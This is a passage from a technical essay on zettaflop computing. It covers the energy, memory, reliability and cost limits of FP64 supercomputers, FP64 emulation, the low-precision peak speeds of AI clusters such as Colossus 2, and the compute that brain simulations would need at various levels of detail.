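The individual factors look doubtful too. In ISC High Performance's *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale*, Jeff McVeigh of Intel said the company's next process, 20A, would improve performance per watt by up to 15 percent. Without help from packaging, a fivefold gain would take about twelve such steps. Intel wrote on its blog that its logic already supported 0.65 volts and that the next step was 0.5 or 0.6. Going from 0.65 to 0.5 volts would save about 40 percent of the switching energy. Intel eventually wanted to reach 0.2 volts, which would save about 90 percent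 compared with 0.65, but said the industry had not committed to it.

Cutress pointed out in the interview that extrapolating the TOP500 trend gave only about 10 exaflops in 2027. The record is now 2.2 exaflops, so even that looks optimistic, and Intel's target is out of reach.

AMD presented a more cautious projection as a warning. At a chip conference in 2023, its chief executive, Lisa Su, assumed that supercomputer speed would keep doubling every 1.2 years and efficiency every 2.2 years. On those trends, a zettaflop machine would arrive around 2035, perform 2,140 gigaflops per watt and draw 500 megawatts, which she compared to a nuclear plant's output. "It's not practical for us to do that," she said. The Next Platform's report doesn't state a number format, but she was extrapolating from Frontier and the supercomputer rankings, which use FP64.

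Neither trend has held. If they had, performance would have grown from one exaflop in mid-2022 to about 13 exaflops by November 2026, and efficiency from Henri's 65 gigaflops per watt to about 230. The actual figures are 2.2 exaflops and 73 gigaflops per watt.

Much of the effort on AMD's chips has gone into improvements that do little for FP64. Su said the MI300, then forthcoming, would bring improvements of 5 to 8 times in speed or efficiency, partly through new number formats. But on HPL, which uses FP64, the Italian energy company Eni's supercomputer with the MI300A is only about 16 percent more efficient than its supercomputer with the older MI250X.

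Japan's next flagship, FugakuNEXT, has much more modest goals for simulation than these plans. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, intends to have it working around 2030, with 5 to 10 times Fugaku's effective performance on simulations, according to JST. Multiplying Fugaku's HPL score by 5 to 10 gives 2.2 to 4.4 exaflops, less than half a percent of a zettaflop. The HPL score could rise by more or less than this, because "effective" performance means speed on real programs, not peak speed. RIKEN also wants world-leading performance in AI, but that depends mostly on low-precision arithmetic.

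### The energy needed to move data

JUPITER uses 15.8 picojoules per operation on HPL, including the energy for everything the machine does besides arithmetic. A one-gigawatt zettaflop machine could use only one picojoule per operation, and a 100-megawatt machine only 0.1 picojoules.

Moving numbers takes much more energy. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and sending it off the chip takes 1 to 10. An FP64 number has 64 bits, so moving it across the chip takes about 38 picojoules, and moving it on or off the chip takes 64 to 640. Even if the one-gigawatt machine used all its power to fetch data, it could fetch only one number from outside the chip for every 64 to 640 operations. At 100 megawatts, it could fetch one for every 640 to 6,400.

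Programs can work within this limit if they use each number many times. Multiplying two blocks of b × b numbers takes 2b³ operations on 2b² input numbers, or b operations per input number. To reach 640 operations per number, a chip would have to work on blocks of 640 × 640. Three of these (two inputs and the result) take up about 10 megabytes, which fits on a chip. Blocks of 6,400 × 6,400 would need about a gigabyte, far more than today's processors can hold beside their arithmetic units. At 100 megawatts, even matrix multiplication therefore requires data movement that uses less energy.

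Su's main remedy was to shorten the distances data travels by stacking memory on top of processors. AMD and Samsung had also experimented with doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory. For certain routines simple enough to run there, this cut the energy of memory access by as much as 85 percent.

Connections between nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) have a similar problem. Liao and colleagues used Tianhe-2, an older Chinese supercomputer, as their example of a balanced design. Each of its nodes does 3 teraflops and has a link of 112 gigabits per second, or about 0.04 bits per operation. Their zettaflop machine would have 10-petaflop nodes with links of 1.6 terabits per second, which is about 230 times less bandwidth per operation. To match Tianhe-2's ratio, each link would have to carry about 370 terabits per second.

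### Memory bandwidth and the HPCG test

Supercomputers achieve higher speeds on HPL than on many other workloads because it consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers. HPCG instead solves equations in which each unknown depends on only a few neighbours, as in a model of heat spreading through a solid. The processor reads each coefficient from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. A coefficient takes 8 bytes and its position in the table of coefficients typically another 4, so the two operations need about 12 bytes from memory, or 6 bytes each.

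The scores below come from TOP500, except for CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, which is in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025).

| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
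| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 38 percent faster on HPCG. Designers have added arithmetic units much faster than they have added ways to supply them with data. Liao and colleagues put long-term growth at 55 percent a year for processor speed and 10 percent for memory access. At those rates, the gap widens almost a thousandfold in 20 years.

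Sustaining a zettaflop on HPCG would take about 45,000 LineShines, which would draw 1.9 terawatts. A machine that reaches a zettaflop on HPL could well reach only 10 exaflops on this kind of program. HPCG is a severe test, and many scientific programs fall between it and HPL. The more often a brain simulation has to read its synapses from memory, the closer it is to HPCG.

### Failures and checkpoints

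Supercomputers fail more often as the number of processors grows. Liao and colleagues cited an average of about five hours between failures for machines of around 10 petaflops, and they expected this to fall to far less than an hour by the exaflop or zettaflop era.

LineShine has 45,360 processors. If each, together with its memory and power supply, failed once in ten years, LineShine would have a failure about every two hours. A zettaflop machine would need 20.6 million of these processors, and something would fail every 15 seconds. Faster processors would reduce the number needed. With the 100,000 much faster nodes that Liao and colleagues imagined, and the same failure rate per node, the average time between failures would be about 53 minutes.

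To avoid starting again after every failure, programs save checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a checkpoint takes time d to save, the average time between failures is M and the program saves at intervals of t, the share of time lost is roughly:

d/t + t/2M

The first term is the fraction of time spent saving, and the second is the fraction spent repeating work, since a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The total loss is smallest when t = √(2dM), where it equals √(2d/M).

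If saving a checkpoint took one minute, the machine with 100,000 nodes would save one about every ten minutes and lose about 20 percent of its time, which is inconvenient but tolerable. With 15 seconds between failures, the program would almost never finish saving a checkpoint before the next failure.

Allowing one minute to save the data may be optimistic. Liao and colleagues allowed for storage that takes in 10 to 100 petabytes per second. At the faster rate, a machine could save 6 exabytes in a minute. At the ratio of memory to speed that participants in the 2007 workshop wanted, a zettaflop machine would have 400 exabytes of memory and need 67 minutes to save its contents, longer than the average time between failures. Programmers can reduce the problem by saving only essential data or by keeping copies in the memory of neighbouring nodes, so that a single failure doesn't require a full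 reload from storage.

### Finding enough parallel work

Clock speeds have barely risen for two decades, so a faster computer has to do more operations at once. LineShine can do 1.8 billion operations in each tick of its clock. At the same clock speed, a zettaflop machine would have to do 645 billion. It would also need many more operations ready to run during delays, such as the wait for data from memory. Liao and colleagues put that wait at about 90 nanoseconds, in which time a zettaflop machine could do 90 trillion operations.

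By Amdahl's law, such a machine would lose half its speed if just one part in 645 billion of the work had to run on a single arithmetic unit. Programmers usually avoid this by giving a larger machine a larger problem, since the part that can't run in parallel often grows more slowly than the rest. HPL allows this because operators can choose the number of equations.

Larger problems take longer, however, because the memory HPL needs grows as n², where n is the number of equations, while the arithmetic grows as n³. If a machine becomes 455 times as fast and has 455 times as much memory, a run that fills the memory takes about 21 times as long. Scaled up this way, a three-hour test on LineShine would take more than two and a half days on a zettaflop machine, with a failure about every hour. Enlarging the problem isn't an option when simulating a human brain in real time, because the number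 of neurons and the deadline are both fixed.

### Cost

El Capitan cost about $600 million. Reaching a zettaflop on HPL would take 553 copies, which would cost about $330 billion, excluding buildings and power stations. DeBenedictis considered $10 billion the most that a major international project might spend, so the price of computing would have to fall by a factor of 33.

The price per teraflop has fallen by much more than 33-fold before. Sandia paid around $100 million for Red Storm's 40 teraflops, or $2.5 million per teraflop. Some 20 years later, El Capitan cost about $210 per teraflop of peak speed, nearly 12,000 times less. At the same average rate, another 33-fold drop would take seven or eight years. Prices may fall more slowly while supercomputer centres compete with AI companies for parts, but cost looks like less of an obstacle than power.

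Electricity would add about $88 million a year at 100 megawatts, $440 million at 500 megawatts and $880 million at a gigawatt. Five years at a gigawatt would cost $4.4 billion, almost half of the $10 billion.

### Emulating FP64 on AI hardware

Chip designers now put most of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can do 67 teraflops of FP64 matrix arithmetic, while its successor, the B200, does only about 40. Some programmers therefore build FP64 results out of many low-precision operations. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. One version multiplies two FP64 matrices, A and B, using 8-bit whole numbers:

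1. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits. Put all the numbers in each row of A on a common scale, and cut them into eight slices of seven bits. Do the same for each column of B. A is now the sum of eight simple matrices, A₁ to A₈, and B the sum of B₁ to B₈.
2. Multiply the slices in pairs on the chip's 8-bit units. The product of two 7-bit numbers has at most 14 bits, so a 32-bit counter can add up about 131,000 of them without any rounding error.
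3. Skip the pairs that affect only digits beyond the precision of the answer. This leaves 36 of the 64 pairs.
4. Scale the 36 results and add them together in FP64.

This method of emulating FP64 saves time if a chip does 8-bit arithmetic more than 36 times as fast as FP64 arithmetic. A newer version uses the remainders from dividing by a set of small numbers and needs only about 15 multiplications. Nvidia quotes up to 200 teraflops of FP64 matrix arithmetic for its Rubin chip with emulation, compared with 33 from the chip's FP64 circuits.

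Emulation differs from the HPL-MxP benchmark, which solves the equations roughly in low precision and then corrects the answer. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on that benchmark, 9.2 times its HPL score. TOP500's rules for HPL exclude this shortcut. Emulation is harder to classify under those rules, because every matrix product can be as accurate as one from real FP64 hardware.

Nvidia argues that it can serve scientists this way without filling its chips with FP64 circuits. AMD, which has kept more of those circuits, doubts that a method that does well on benchmarks will be reliable in real simulations. One reason for concern is that the first step puts all the numbers in a row on a common scale. With eight slices, a number a million times smaller than the largest in its row keeps only about 36 of its 53 digits. This often does no harm, because small numbers contribute little to the total,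 but it can ruin the answer if the large ones cancel out. Three more slices would restore the lost digits but raise the number of multiplications from 36 to 66. Emulation software also needs special steps for infinities and invalid results, which FP64 hardware handles automatically.

Emulation could well produce a sudden jump in HPL scores if TOP500 accepts it, but it would do less to reduce power consumption. Multiplying two 53-digit binary numbers directly takes about 2,800 single-digit products, and the 36 small multiplications take about 1,800. The newer version might bring this below 1,000. That is perhaps a threefold saving, before counting the work of slicing and recombining, whereas a one-gigawatt zettaflop machine needs a 14-fold improvement. Because the scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication, a program limited by memory bandwidth, such as HPCG, would run no faster.

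## Zettaflops in low precision: the AI clusters

If low-precision arithmetic counts, at least three AI data centres already have a peak speed above a zettaflop. The fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a peak of about 2.2 zettaflops in 8-bit arithmetic but less than 5 exaflops in FP64. It can reach its highest speeds only when multiplying matrices. A brain simulation could store synapses as low-precision numbers, but the equations for a neuron's voltage need higher precision.

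### Counting the chips

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines a SpaceX stock-market filing with satellite images of the site. The filing lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, 110,000 newer GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI infers from the cooling and power equipment that the expansion was in place by June 2026.

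"Processor" is ambiguous here because Nvidia also sells the GB200 as a module with two graphics chips. The filing appears to count single chips, since it lists 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 processors, or 1.9 kilowatts each, and two of these chips alone can draw 2.4 kilowatts.

The GB200 uses a chip design called Blackwell, and the GB300 uses Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia publishes two peak speeds for most formats, dense and sparse. The sparse figure assumes that half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them. It counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. The dense figures per chip are:

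| Format | Blackwell (teraflops) | Blackwell Ultra (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The 16-bit figures are half the 8-bit ones, based on slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024) that give the operations per tick in each format. Nvidia's pages are inconsistent about the 8-bit speed of Blackwell Ultra. A specification for the DGX GB300 rack labels its 8-bit speed "without sparsity", which would mean 10,000 teraflops per chip. But Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* puts the chip's dense 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, which fits only 5,000 teraflops.

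OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is almost as large as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 302,400 Blackwell Ultra chips there on 1 November. The site's total computing capacity implies about 100,800 Blackwell chips as well. Multiplying the chips at both sites by their peaks gives these totals, in zettaflops:

| Format | Colossus 2 (440,000 chips) | Stargate Abilene (403,200 chips) |
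|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.0049 | 0.0045 |
| 16-bit, dense | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 4.40 | 4.03 |
| 4-bit, dense | 6.05 | 5.54 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 8.80 | 8.06 |

The same hardware can therefore be rated at 1.1 or 8.8 zettaflops, depending on which AI format is used. Its speed in sparse 4-bit arithmetic is about 1,800 times its speed in FP64. Even the FP64 figure is higher than LineShine's peak of 2.7 exaflops, though about 90 percent of the cluster's FP64 performance comes from the older quarter of its chips.

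When Colossus 2 became a zettaflop machine also depends on the format. On Epoch AI's timeline, the dense peak of Colossus 2 passed a zettaflop in 4-bit arithmetic by October 2025, in 8-bit by April 2026 and in 16-bit by June. The 16-bit claim is the least certain, because it relies on the expansion that Epoch AI inferred from the equipment. Without the chips in that expansion, the total would be 0.55 zettaflops. Abilene is only 1 percent above the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would fall below if the chip count were slightly too high.

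The third site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of 818,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 1.6 zettaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it first for power, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and another of its pages gives 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2. The figures in the ranking also leave out cooling, and Epoch AI's usual allowance for sites of this kind would raise Colossus 2 from 946 megawatts to about 1.3 gigawatts.

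### "Zettascale" as a product name

When Intel announced its zettascale project in 2021, it meant one zettaflop in FP64. Oracle (2025) uses the word differently for Zettascale10, a cluster it sells with "up to" 800,000 Nvidia chips and 16 zettaflops of peak performance. Oracle doesn't state the number format in its announcement, but the peak works out to 20,000 teraflops per chip, which is exactly Nvidia's sparse 4-bit figure for both Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

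With 800,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the cluster would have a dense peak of 12 zettaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, 4 in 8-bit and 2 in 16-bit. Its FP64 peak would be 1.1 exaflops, about 14,000 times less than the advertised number. A cluster made entirely of the older Blackwell chips would reach 32 exaflops in FP64 but only 8 zettaflops in dense 4-bit arithmetic.

Oracle was also describing a product it planned to deliver from the second half of 2026. It said it was deploying the design at Abilene, which now has about half the design's maximum number of chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand that site to 2.1 gigawatts but has decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI projects that the site will stay at its present 824 megawatts. Colossus 2 is still growing, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.6 zettaflops in 8-bit arithmetic in early 2027.

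Governments publish similar totals. An official told Global Times that China's "intelligent computing capacity" reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September (*China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*, 2026). The article doesn't give the precision behind this figure, only that the measure differs from the FP64 speed used by TOP500. The whole country has a little over twice the capacity of Colossus 2 if the figure refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, but only 18 percent more if it refers to dense 8-bit arithmetic.

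Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing installed worldwide, or about 30 zettaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the FP64 record on the TOP500 list has taken 2.6 years to double.

### Peak speed and useful speed

Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for repairs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3 model used 38 to 43 percent of the 16-bit peak speed of up to 16,384 H100 chips. At 40 percent of peak, Colossus 2 would do 0.44 zettaflops of useful 16-bit arithmetic, but only if its three users gave the whole site to one job. Sustaining one zettaflop at the same percentage would take a million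 Blackwell chips.

Shorter number formats raise peak speed more than useful speed. Nvidia reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips completed a standard test, part of the training of a 405-billion-parameter language model, in 64.6 minutes with 4-bit arithmetic. This was 1.9 times as fast as the previous 8-bit entry, although the chip's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. Software improvements between the two entries may account for part of the gain.

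HPL-MxP is the closest thing to a TOP500 ranking for low-precision machines. It solves the same kind of equations as HPL, written Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns:

1. Split A into two triangular tables, using low-precision arithmetic. This takes about (2/3)n^3 operations for n equations.
2. Use the triangular tables to find an approximate x.
3. Calculate the error, b − Ax, in FP64.
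4. Use the same tables to find a correction, add it to x and repeat from step 3 until the error is small enough.

Each round of correction takes about 4n^2 operations. With ten million equations, that is less than a millionth of the work in the first step, so nearly all the arithmetic can use short numbers and the answer still has FP64 accuracy. The method fails if the equations are so sensitive to small errors that the first answer is useless.

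The June 2026 results from TOP500 put El Capitan first:

| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Gain over HPL |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

LineShine gains least from low precision because it has no accelerators designed for it. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had the largest gain on the list, a factor of 24.4, which brought its score to about 3.3 exaflops. A zettaflop is 60 times El Capitan's score. Colossus 2 could probably beat El Capitan by a wide margin, but its 2.2 zettaflops is a calculated peak, not a timed result.

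### Why short numbers are cheap

A chip multiplies two binary numbers much as a person does long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding the results. Multiplying two numbers with n significant digits takes n^2 single-digit products, so the area and energy of a multiplier grow roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP64 needs about 2,800 of these products. The usual 16-bit format, FP16, keeps 11 significant digits and needs 121 products. The common 8-bit format keeps 4 digits and needs 16 products, and the 4-bit format keeps 2 digits and needs 4 products.

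Multiplying is only part of the work, because the chip must also fetch the numbers and add the products into a longer running total. On Blackwell, halving the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8, or from 8 to 4, only doubles the operations per clock cycle, although the multiplier needs far fewer single-digit products.

Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows the effect within a single machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflops in FP64, 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 40 exaflops in 4-bit, which is 126 times the FP64 figure. Its measured HPL score is 221 petaflops, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). On Blackwell Ultra, the 4-bit peak is almost 11,000 times the FP64 peak. The difference in multiplier size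 explains only a small part of that gap. The ratio is so high because Nvidia has removed most of the FP64 circuits to make room for others.

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds shared scales to make up for its small range of values. Each block of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale, and the whole table shares a 32-bit scale. A block of very small weights can then use the full range of 4-bit values instead of rounding to zero. The block scales bring the storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia says AI models often lose less than about 1 percent of their accuracy when using this format instead of 8-bit arithmetic.

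### Whether a cluster counts as a zettaflop computer

The case for counting Colossus 2 as a zettaflop computer is fairly good. The argument that a zettaflop computer could run a brain doesn't specify 64-bit numbers, and nothing in a brain is accurate to sixteen decimal digits. The builders have also found the money and the power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, 3.6 times DeBenedictis's $10 billion for a major international project. Distance isn't an obvious objection either. Oracle keeps its clusters within a two-kilometre radius, so a signal in optical fibre takes about 20 millionths of a second to cross one, a fiftieth of the duration of a nerve cell's spike.

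Colossus 2 reaches a zettaflop in only one kind of arithmetic. Its highest speeds come from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small, full blocks of numbers. They suit a brain's wiring poorly because most pairs of neurons aren't connected. A table with a row and a column for each of 86 billion neurons would have 7.4 × 10^21 entries, and with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, only one entry in 7 million to 74 million would hold a connection. A simulation has to skip the empty entries, but Nvidia's sparsity feature skips only half the entries, in a fixed pattern. A programmer could group well-connected neurons into blocks, though most blocks would still be largely empty.

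Calculations that don't fit this form run on the chip's ordinary units. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 5,760 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, or 80 per chip, and Blackwell Ultra at about 83 per chip. All of Colossus 2 would therefore reach about 36 exaflops, or about 3.6% of a zettaflop. For a simulation that does most of its work on these units, Colossus 2 would be an exascale machine with 13 times LineShine's peak speed, but using 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

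Colossus 2 is therefore a zettaflop computer for training AI models, but not for arbitrary programs. How close a brain simulation could come to the cluster's low-precision speed depends partly on which of the simulation's numbers can be represented with few bits.

### Neuron models in reduced precision

Synaptic weights, which set how strongly a spike affects the next cell, tolerate low-precision numbers best. In *Dynamical characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) simulated networks of point neurons whose weights could take only a few values. They compared firing statistics instead of individual spikes because even a tiny rounding error can shift spike times in a chaotic network.

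Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value distorted the activity. The firing statistics were preserved when the team chose values that kept the average and variance of each neuron's total input the same. In networks where the number of inputs varied enough between neurons, even replacing all the weights with their average preserved the statistics. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, so errors in individual weights largely cancel if they have no common bias. However, the result applies to networks with fixed weights and provides little evidence about whether a network could store a particular memory in them.

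Voltages need more digits, because a simulation changes them in many small steps. For example, a neuron might rest at −70 millivolts and move 1 percent of the way back to rest in each step of 0.1 milliseconds. If it is at −68 millivolts, the next step should move it by 0.02 millivolts. But FP16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart, and the change is less than half that gap, so the computer rounds the voltage back to −68 and it never gets closer to rest. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI, the neuron would get stuck anywhere within about 12 millivolts of rest.

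Storing the voltage as its difference from the resting potential solves this problem in FP16, because FP16 numbers are more closely spaced near zero. It doesn't help in 8-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers usually differ by 7 to 12 percent, so rounding always erases a 1 percent change.

Compartment models have a worse version of the problem. Their equations are stiff, meaning that some quantities change much faster than others. The time step must be short enough to follow the fastest, so the slowest barely change in each step. Suppose an ion channel opens gradually from 0 to 1 with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and the simulation takes steps of 0.025 milliseconds. Each step should close a four-thousandth of the remaining distance. If the computer adds these changes in FP16, the channel sticks at exactly one half, because the next change is too small to alter the rounded value.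 The current between two neighbouring compartments also depends on a small difference between their voltages, which rounding can easily erase.

Better rounding can recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, Hopkins, Mikaitis, Lester and Furber (2020) tested this on the Izhikevich neuron, a point-neuron model with two equations that can imitate many firing patterns. They used fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and no exponent, because Furber's brain-simulation computer, SpiNNaker, had no floating-point hardware.

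One of those equations multiplies the square of the voltage by 0.04. With 15 binary digits after the point, the nearest value to 0.04 is about 0.0400085. At −65 millivolts, that error adds 0.036 millivolts per millisecond to the voltage's rate of change, enough to shift later spikes.

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close the exact result is to the nearest representable number on each side. A change equal to a tenth of the gap between two such numbers moves the result one time in ten, so the average is right. Across several firing patterns and solution methods, fixed-point arithmetic with stochastic rounding gave smaller spike-timing errors than ordinary rounding or 32-bit floating point. But the main results were for 32-bit numbers, which are eight times as long as the 4-bit numbers used for Oracle's 16-zettaflop figure.

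The same difficulty affects learning over a much longer time. If a synapse has a weight of 1 and each pairing of spikes should add 0.0001, ordinary rounding in FP16 discards every addition, so ten thousand pairings that should double the weight would leave it unchanged.

Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues (2012) studied an extreme case in *Is a 4-bit synaptic weight resolution enough?*, simulating a neuromorphic chip whose synaptic weights could take only 16 values. They found 4 bits sufficient for a network that learned to detect synchronised inputs. The weights could be this short because each synapse added up the effects of many spike pairings in a separate circuit and changed its weight only when the total was large enough. A program on an AI cluster could do the same by keeping a longer running total for each synapse, but these totals would take up much of the memory saved by shortening the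 weights.

A point-neuron simulation with fixed weights could therefore use low-precision numbers for almost everything except the voltages, and updating the voltages is a small part of the work when each cell has thousands of synapses. A detailed compartment model does most of its arithmetic in the stiff equations, so the relevant speed of Colossus 2 is closer to its 36 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, or 4.9 exaflops if the equations need 64-bit arithmetic.

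## How many operations a second a brain simulation needs

A real-time simulation of a human brain could take as little as 4 × 10^14 FLOPS or more than 10^25, depending on how much of the biology it includes. One zettaflop is far more than enough for a model that treats each neuron as a single unit, roughly enough for one that divides every neuron into 10,000 electrical segments, and thousands of times too slow for one that also tracks the chemistry inside each segment. Matching a person's abilities is a different problem, for which about 10^15 FLOPS might be enough.

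### Levels of detail

A simulation can leave out small-scale processes if the larger-scale ones don't depend on their details, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following every atom, but they have to follow a turbulent fluid's smallest eddies to predict its flow. Whole-brain emulation works only if the brain has scale separation at some level. If the motion of single molecules regularly changed what a person did, a model made of neurons and synapses could not emulate the brain, however fast it ran.

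Their roadmap lists eleven levels at which the cut-off might lie. They give no speed for the first two, which describe the brain as modules or regions, or for the last, which covers quantum effects. For the other eight they multiplied the number of items to update, the operations per item and the steps per second:

| Level | Items to update | Operations per item | Steps per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
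| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of proteins | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Locations of proteins | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
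| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The roadmap's figure of 10^18 operations a second for the spiking network looks like a mistake, because the factors multiply to 10^19. The one-millisecond time step is based on evidence that spike timing may matter to within 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds.

The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into compartments small enough for the voltage to be nearly the same throughout each one. A voltage applied at one point on a nerve fibre fades over a few millimetres, which would allow compartments 100 to 200 micrometres long, but many neurons branch so densely that they need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, which gives about 10,000 per neuron. Ion channels, the pores that let charge through the cell membrane, open in about 0.1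 milliseconds, so the model takes 10,000 steps a second.

At the level of metabolites, the model tracks 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. The estimate keeps the thousand operations and the 0.1-millisecond step, and both probably overstate the computation that chemistry needs. The usual equation for a reaction takes only a few multiplications and additions, so a chemical would need a thousand operations only if it took part in a great many reactions. Some processes in the cell happen within a millisecond, but others take hours or weeks. If a simulation could update each concentration ten times a second instead of 10,000, the figure would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 operations a second.

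Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. This was an informal poll on a question nobody had tested, so it shows little more than what specialists expected.

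Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a billion-dollar project could afford each level. For the spiking network, they estimated 2008 if supercomputer trends continued and 2023 under the slower trend for ordinary computers. Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022, so the slower trend was nearly right. For electrophysiology, the same two trends gave 2022 and 2049. The first date has passed, and the required 10^22 FLOPS is still about 4,500 times LineShine's speed.

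### The cost of a neuron

The roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology relies on a table in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004). The table lists the number of operations that each of eleven single-neuron models needs to simulate one millisecond.

The cheapest is the integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage v changes in each one-millisecond step according to:

new v = v + I + a − bv

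Here I is the input current, and a and b are constants. The step takes one multiplication and three additions or subtractions. The program then compares v with a threshold and resets v if the neuron has fired, which brings the total to about five operations.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, is much closer to the biology. It calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes, and how the resulting currents change the voltage. It has to follow the shape of each spike, so it needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes about 120 operations, or 1,200 per millisecond. Izhikevich assumed that each exponential takes ten operations. The standard form of the model has six exponentials, so they account for about half of the operations in each step.

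Multiplying the number of operations per neuron per simulated millisecond by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons gives the operations per second needed for a whole brain. These counts cover only the cell body, but to a first approximation each extra compartment adds the same number of operations.

| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | FLOPS for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
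| Izhikevich's own model | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 100 compartments | 120,000 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 1.0 × 10^21 |

The last row is one zettaflop. None of the rows includes synapses.

Izhikevich advised avoiding the integrate-and-fire neuron, the model that needs the least computation, "by all means" except when trying to prove something mathematically. Real neurons can fire in bursts, fire more slowly during a steady input, or fire after an inhibitory signal ends, and the integrate-and-fire neuron can do none of these. His own model reproduces all 20 of the firing patterns he considered with about a ninetieth of the computation that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs.

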